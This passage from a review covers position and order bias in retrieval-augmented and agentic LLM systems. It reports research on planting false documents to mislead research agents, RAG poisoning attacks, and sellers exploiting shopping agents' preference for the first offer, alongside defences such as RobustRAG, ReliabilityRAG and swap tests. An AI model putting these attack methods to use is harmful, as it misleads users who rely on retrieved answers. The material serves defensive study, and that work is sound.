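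The difference is probably because an agent that reads most of its results will find a false document wherever it is listed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their agents relied more on a document's relevance than on its rank. Unlike Xiao and Yu, they also did not pair each false document with a page arguing for the right conclusion, so there may have been little in the results that directly contradicted the false documents.

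The timing of the false documents mattered far more. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 40.5 percent of its reports when the documents arrived before the research began, 44.2 percent when they arrived during it, and 85.5 percent when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. This looks like a recency effect, but a late arrival also left the agent no time to find contrary evidence. An outsider would struggle to exploit the effect of timing, because a web page arrives whenever one of the agent's searches happens to return it.

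Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's commercial product Gemini Deep Research. Its reports adopted the false conclusion 27 percent of the time with one false document and 54 percent with three. This shows that a deployed system can be misled, but the test didn't measure the effect of rank because the researchers supplied the documents directly instead of through search.

### Shopping agents and the first offer

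In shopping, rank and time of arrival can also have very different effects. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with them and accept an offer. When a search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position on the list almost equally often. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, chose the third business listed 57 percent of the time for restaurants and 67 percent for contractors.

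But all the models strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time. In the research agents, by contrast, late arrivals had the most influence. The shopping agents could stop as soon as they had an acceptable offer, while the research agents had to finish collecting material before they wrote. An agent that accepts the first offer without waiting for the others has not compared them, so its choice does not show that it found the first more convincing. If the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent accepts the first.

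If an agent favors the first offer it receives, a seller could gain by answering faster than its rivals, and response speed is easier to control than search ranking. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for booking agents, includes a check for this effect because the choices of an agent that takes whatever comes first reveal nothing about its preferences for price or quality.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that position had large effects on an agent's choices when it saw every option at once. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, which let them estimate the effect of position separately. Each of three models made nearly 4,000 choices.

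All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If all eight products were identical, Claude would choose the one in the bottom right corner an estimated 4.5 percent of the time. Moving that product to one of the middle places in the top row would make Claude about five times as likely to choose it. Moving it to the top left corner would have about half that effect.

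Moving a product from the bottom row to the top made up for roughly a doubling of its price for Claude and GPT-4.1, and for a price increase of about 17 percent for Gemini.

The effect of position does not depend on how the page looks. When Allouah and colleagues gave the models a plain ranked list without images, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product and Gemini the third. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference in either format.

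This seems to conflict with the even choices in the simulated market, which also tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But agents in that market started from the list and could contact several businesses before paying, while the agent in the mock shop chose directly from the page. Both experiments used commercial models in artificial shops, so neither measures how a deployed shopping service responds to rank.

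The position a model favours may also change when the model is updated. Allouah and colleagues found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top. A seller who had learned to aim for the bottom row would have had the wrong target after the update.

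## Defences and what each one costs

A system can be unaffected by order and still be deceived. If an attacker has planted every document in the context, the model will probably give the attacker's answer whatever order the documents are in, so its flip rate will be zero. A defence may therefore remove the order effect without limiting the harm of a false document, or the reverse.

### Instructions, shuffling and better placement

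The easiest defence to apply is an instruction, but it achieves little. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), models had to find the most common label among 2,000 items. Reminding them to use all the items changed their accuracy only slightly. Choosing a larger model may not be enough either, since *Stable-RAG* (2026) reports clear sensitivity to document order in Qwen3 models of every size it tested.

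Shuffling the documents at random also needs no extra model calls. It stops an attacker from choosing a position, but the model still favours some positions, so the same question can get different answers when asked again. In the *MisleadQA* experiment, false passages misled models far more often when they came first. Shuffling would replace the higher and lower rates with their average. This would help against an attacker who can get a page into first place, but it would make things worse if the page would otherwise have come later.

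A developer can also exploit the model's bias towards certain positions. *Attention Basin* (2025) describes a method that measures which positions receive the most attention and puts the most relevant documents there. With five documents per question, average accuracy on HotpotQA was 44.7 percent, compared with 42.6 to 43.6 percent for four other arrangements. But a planted document often ranks as the most relevant, and this method would then put it where it receives the most attention.

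### Averaging over orders

Averaging removes the order effect by running the model on several orders and combining the results. Suppose a model reads one page supporting YES and one supporting NO. Its log-odds of YES, the natural logarithm of the odds, are +1.0 with the YES page first and −0.4 with the NO page first. These correspond to probabilities of 73 and 40 percent, so the answer flips. The average is

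$$\frac{1.0+(-0.4)}{2}=0.3$$

or about 57 percent, so the system answers YES whichever page the retriever ranked first. Each order had moved the log-odds 0.7 away from this average, in opposite directions.

Averaging the two probabilities also gives about 57 percent. Both methods always choose the same answer when there are two orders, but they can disagree when there are more. A majority vote would end in a tie here. Averaging can expose false confidence. Qwen3-8B was practically certain of opposite answers to the cholesterol question depending on the order, so its average probability would be about 50 percent.

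With more than a few documents, there are too many orders to run them all, so a system has to take a sample. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* reports that the spread caused by order falls roughly with the square root of the number of orders averaged. If the standard deviation between single orders is $s$, the average over $k$ random orders has a standard deviation of about

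$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Halving the spread therefore takes four times as many model calls, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

In the current version of *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measured how much averaging helps in practice. They reordered the worked examples that preceded a multiple-choice mathematics question in the prompt. Log loss penalises giving the right answer a low probability, so lower is better.

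| Orders averaged | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.542 | 43.2% |
| 2 | 1.516 | 42.6% |
| 4 | 1.502 | 43.0% |
| 8 | 1.495 | 42.9% |

Each doubling of the compute gave about half the improvement of the previous one, and accuracy did not improve at all. A separate test on 1,200 general-knowledge questions suggests why. The average over 16 orders got 359 questions wrong, and the model had got 319 of those wrong in every order, so averaging could not recover the right answer to them.

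Chlon and colleagues tested averaging over different orders of the evidence on 3,059 questions, each with 3 to 60 pieces of evidence. Averaging raised the typical probability of each token in the right answer by about 11 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. They warn against averaging when order carries meaning, as it does in a chronological record.

A common way to reduce the number of calls is to use only cyclic orders, such as ABCDE, BCDEA and CDEAB. For five documents, the five cyclic orders put each document in each position once, but they don't balance which of two documents comes first. A comes before B in four of the five, so if A and B conflict, most of the order effect between them could remain. Adding the reverse of each order corrects this but takes ten calls instead of five.

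Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare cyclic orders of the documents and choose the one that makes the question most probable to the model. They do this because models tend to answer better in such orders. The method needs no answer key, but it selects one order instead of cancelling the order effect. It also measures how well the documents fit the question, and a planted document can fit as well as a true one.

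### Attention that treats documents as a set

Other methods change the model so that it cannot detect the order of the documents. The causal mask and the position encodings each reveal that order, so a complete solution has to change both.

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) introduced Set-Based Prompting in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*. The method starts every document at the same position number and prevents its tokens from attending to other documents. Text after the documents can attend to all of them. The researchers proved that reordering the documents cannot change the output. The method needs no training and uses slightly less computation than usual.

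Processing inputs so that their order cannot affect the output can reduce accuracy, because the model never saw inputs in that form during training. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy mostly stayed within the range produced by reordering the options, but for Llama 3 models on one set of exam questions it was about as low as with the worst order. In a test with ten documents, McIlroy-Young and colleagues got the best results from a limited version that handled the documents in smaller groups, but that version does not guarantee that order has no effect.

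Processing the documents separately may be especially limiting when they conflict, because the model cannot compare them until it reaches the text that follows. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, avoid this with PINE, which lets every document attend to every other. When the model processes a document, PINE treats that document as the last in the list. It orders the others by how much attention they would receive if position had no effect, placing those that would receive the most attention nearest to the document being processed.

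On the "lost in the middle" task, PINE was 1.2 points more accurate than ordinary inference for Llama-3-70B with 10 documents, and 2.0 points less accurate with 20. With 20 documents, it took about eight times as long as ordinary inference. When a model had to choose the better of two responses, PINE took about twice as long, roughly the same as running both orders. PINE and averaging were also nearly equal in overall accuracy on that task, at 66.7 and 65.9 percent for Llama-3-8B, but PINE did better on the reasoning questions, at 73.4 percent compared with 69.0.

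PINE's guarantee can fail in practice. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoToR* that a computer's limited numerical precision can produce ties between importance scores, and the result may then depend on the original order. They measured a tie rate of 42.3 percent with 30 items. Their method, RoToR, sorts the items once, for instance alphabetically, and uses that sequence throughout. With 30 items, it took 43 percent less time than PINE.

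But alphabetical sorting replaces one order with another. In RoToR, the tokens after the documents still attend to them in sorted order, so an attacker might be able to change a page's position by changing its opening words. The problem is clearer in an ordinary model that receives its documents in alphabetical order. Its flip rate would be zero because the retriever's order wouldn't affect its input, but it would still have its position bias.

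Training can recover much of the lost accuracy. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) reports that training on prompts in the set format significantly improved the accuracy of Set-Based Prompting. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) trained models with a similar design and reported equal or better accuracy at the original speed.

In the most recent comparison, *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on small models that choose from a list of options in a single pass. Tree attention, which processes the options as parallel branches after a shared question, removed order sensitivity completely. It lowered accuracy by 1.1 points without retraining, but caused no average loss when they trained the model with it. Training the model on many different orders without changing its attention had little effect.

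These results come mainly from tests with answer options or tasks in which one document holds the answer, so it is uncertain how accurate set-based attention is on contradictory documents. Using it also requires access to the model's internals. Companies that sell a model through an online interface rarely allow this, so averaging is often the only choice for those models.

### Answering from each document separately

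A system can limit the harm from a false document by keeping it separate from the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage alone and then combines the answers. A planted passage can still spoil its own answer, but it cannot change how the model reads the other passages.

Voting shows how this leads to a guarantee. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages, one of them planted. Of the nine genuine passages, five give one answer, three give another and one gives none. The planted passage can raise the second answer to four votes at most, so the first still wins. In general, an answer is safe if its lead among the genuine passages is greater than the number of planted ones, regardless of the planted passages' text or position.

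Free-form answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" should count as the same vote. One version of RobustRAG counts the keywords in the separate answers, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from them. It counts each keyword once per answer, so repeating a keyword in a planted passage doesn't raise its count. It also sorts the keywords alphabetically, so the order of the passages has no effect when each answer is based on one passage.

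On RealtimeQA, RobustRAG was right 71 percent of the time without an attack, compared with 69 percent for an undefended system. For 38 percent of questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that no attack within the assumed limit would make the answer wrong. They mainly tested attacks that planted one passage in ten. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of actual attacks from over 90 percent to about 10 percent.

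If a model reads passages one at a time, ten passages require ten short answers and a final one. The system can produce the ten in parallel, which reduces the delay. The larger drawback is lost information, because the model cannot combine facts from different passages. Reading passages in larger groups reduces this loss, but each planted passage can then affect how the model uses more genuine ones. No version of this defence can help when planted passages outnumber the useful ones.

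### ReliabilityRAG step by step

Shen and colleagues designed ReliabilityRAG to keep more of the information. It uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust, then lets the model read those documents together:

1. The model answers the question from each document alone. The system discards any document that leads to "I don't know".
2. A smaller language model checks each pair of answers for contradiction.
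3. The system draws a graph with a point for each document and a line between two documents if the estimated probability of contradiction is at least 50 percent.
4. It finds the largest set of documents with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
5. The model answers the question again from that set.

Here is an invented example with five documents about when a bridge opened.

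| Rank | Answer from this document alone | Contradicts documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1912 | 4 |
| 2 | 1912 | 4 |
| 3 | May 1912 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | 1915 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | August 1912 | 3, 4 |

No set of four documents is consistent, and the only consistent sets of three are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. The system chooses {1, 2, 3} because document 3 ranks above document 5. If an attacker had planted documents 4 and 5, the system would discard both. But if the attacker had planted document 3, the same rule would keep it and discard the true month.

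The guarantee covers attacks on at most a fifth of the documents. If the contradiction checker is accurate enough, the chance that a planted document remains falls exponentially as the number of documents grows. With a perfect checker, the system keeps every genuine document and removes every planted one, as long as most of the documents are genuine.

With ten documents, two of them planted, the formula requires that the checker wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than 6.25 percent of pairs of genuine answers, and the limit tightens as the list grows. The checker was wrong on about 9 percent of an ordinary test and 30 percent of a deliberately difficult one. These rates are not directly comparable with the limit, because the tests also required the checker to distinguish agreement from irrelevance, but they give no assurance that the guarantee applies to a list of ten.

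The results are still strong. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions when one of the ten documents contained an instruction to give a wrong answer.

| Model | Defence | No attack | Planted first | Planted last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.2% | 40.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 46.4% | 44.4% | 44.0% |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 60.0% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 58.4% | 37.4% | 9.6% |
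| Llama-3.2-3B | RobustRAG | 51.4% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ReliabilityRAG | 60.2% | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG did better than RobustRAG in every column. It also raised the accuracy of the two smaller models when there was no attack, probably because it discarded irrelevant documents. The difference between the two defences was greater for biographies, where the answer has to combine many facts. Without an attack, Mistral scored 73.5 with ReliabilityRAG and 58.6 with RobustRAG.

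For ten documents, the method needs up to eleven answers from the main model and 45 checks by the smaller model. For 50 documents, Shen and colleagues use a version that needs less computation. It draws 20 random pairs of documents, generates an answer from each pair and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. The chance of drawing a document falls by a tenth with each step down the ranking. On RealtimeQA, Mistral was right 72 percent of the time with no planted document or with one in last place, but only 54 percent of the time with one in first place.

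The sampling explains much of that pattern. Under the weighting formula, the last document has only about a 2 percent chance of appearing in any of the 20 pairs, while the first appears in almost four on average. The system is safe from a planted document in last place mostly because it hardly ever reads that document, and it would miss a genuine one there just as often.

### Using rank without inheriting the bias

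The two defences differ in whether they treat a document's search rank as evidence of its reliability. Shen and colleagues criticise earlier methods for treating documents as an unordered set, since search engine developers have spent decades improving how their systems demote untrustworthy pages. Xiang and colleagues avoid relying on rank because attackers can manipulate it.

Whether a model should favour higher-ranked documents depends on what produced the ranking. A web search engine may consider a site's reputation, but a retriever in a company's own database usually measures only how closely a document resembles the question. An attacker can plant a document written to match the question, so favouring higher ranks can help the attacker.

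When ReliabilityRAG receives only two pages and they contradict each other, it keeps the first and discards the second, because each page is a consistent set of one and the system prefers the earlier page. In the health experiment, it would have kept an incorrect page whenever that page came first and the checker detected the contradiction. The method suits questions with one correct answer, because on a question that divides experts it could remove every page on the smaller side.

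A system can use rank more cautiously by keeping it separate from the model's own order effect. Suppose the higher-ranked page was right in 60 percent of past conflicts, which gives it odds of 1.5 to 1, or log-odds of 0.41. In the averaging example, the two pages together gave YES log-odds of 0.3. Including rank raises this to 0.71, a 67 percent probability of YES, if the YES page ranks higher, and lowers it to −0.11, or 47 percent, if the NO page does. This assumes that rank adds information that the text does not contain.

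The model in that example shifted its log-odds by 0.7 because of position, which would be justified only if higher-ranked pages were right about 67 percent of the time. A developer can use past questions to measure how often those pages are right, whereas the model's preference is determined by its architecture, training and prompt.

### Duplicates and genuine variety

Averaging and set-based attention do not correct for repetition, and voting can make the problem worse. If an attacker plants three paraphrases of a false claim and there are only two genuine passages, the false answer wins three votes to two. Removing duplicates before the vote would leave one planted passage against two genuine ones.

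Finding near-duplicates requires a similarity threshold. A strict one will miss paraphrases, while a loose one will remove independent reports of the same event. Deleting a copy is normally better than labelling it, because a note about reprinted reports made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true claims as well as false ones.

Deleting too many pages is risky because having many sound pages on a subject helps protect against poisoned ones. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and seven existing defences, and found that the defences gave only partial protection. When they added more texts with correct answers to the Natural Questions collection, the success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62 to 11 percent. A stronger attack's success rate fell from 88 percent, but it still succeeded half the time.

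Detectors trained to recognise attacks can remove some planted documents before any of these steps, but they also remove some clean ones. The abstention score that Han and colleagues proposed is used at the end of the process to withhold doubtful answers.

### A swap test for developers

Published results are a poor substitute for testing the system itself, because a change of template can alter the size of an order effect or even reverse it. A developer could proceed as follows:

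1. **Collect about 500 different questions** from the system's own subject, each with a known answer, a document supporting it and one supporting a wrong answer. Many documents on a few questions are not an adequate substitute.
2. **Write at least four templates.** Some should put the question before the documents and others after, with and without document numbers. Within each template, only the documents should change places. Dates and source names should move with the documents they belong to.
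3. **Run each question three times per template**, once in each order and once more in the first order. The repeat measures how often answers change by chance. With 500 questions and four templates, this takes 6,000 calls.
4. **Report the flip rate and the accuracy gap for each template.** An average over templates could hide effects that run in opposite directions. If 15 percent of answers change in the swap and 4 percent change in the repeat, order accounts for roughly 11 points.
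5. **Repeat the test with as many documents as the system normally uses**, in cyclic orders and their reverses.
6. **Test planted documents separately.** Put one in the first, middle and last place while keeping the genuine documents the same, then try several at once. Record how often the system gives the attacker's answer.

The fifth step matters because sensitivity to order can grow with the length of the list. Liu, Go and colleagues found that, in the worst order, OpenAI's decision model lost 2 percent of its average accuracy with four options and 56 percent with 151. They also recommend reporting the share of questions a model gets right in every order tested. To calculate the flip rate over several orders, they compare every pair of orders. If a model gives one answer in four orders and another in the fifth, four of the ten pairs differ, so its flip rate on that question is 40 percent.

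The number of questions needed depends on the smallest accuracy gap worth detecting. For a flip rate $f$ and a gap $g$, both as fractions, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level needs about

$$n=\frac{7.84\,(f-g^2)}{g^2}$$

questions. With a flip rate of 15 percent, a gap of 5 points requires about 460 questions and a gap of 2 points about 2,900. The flip rate itself needs fewer, since 500 questions would measure a rate of 15 percent to within about 3 points. The developer should repeat the test whenever the model, the template or the retriever changes.
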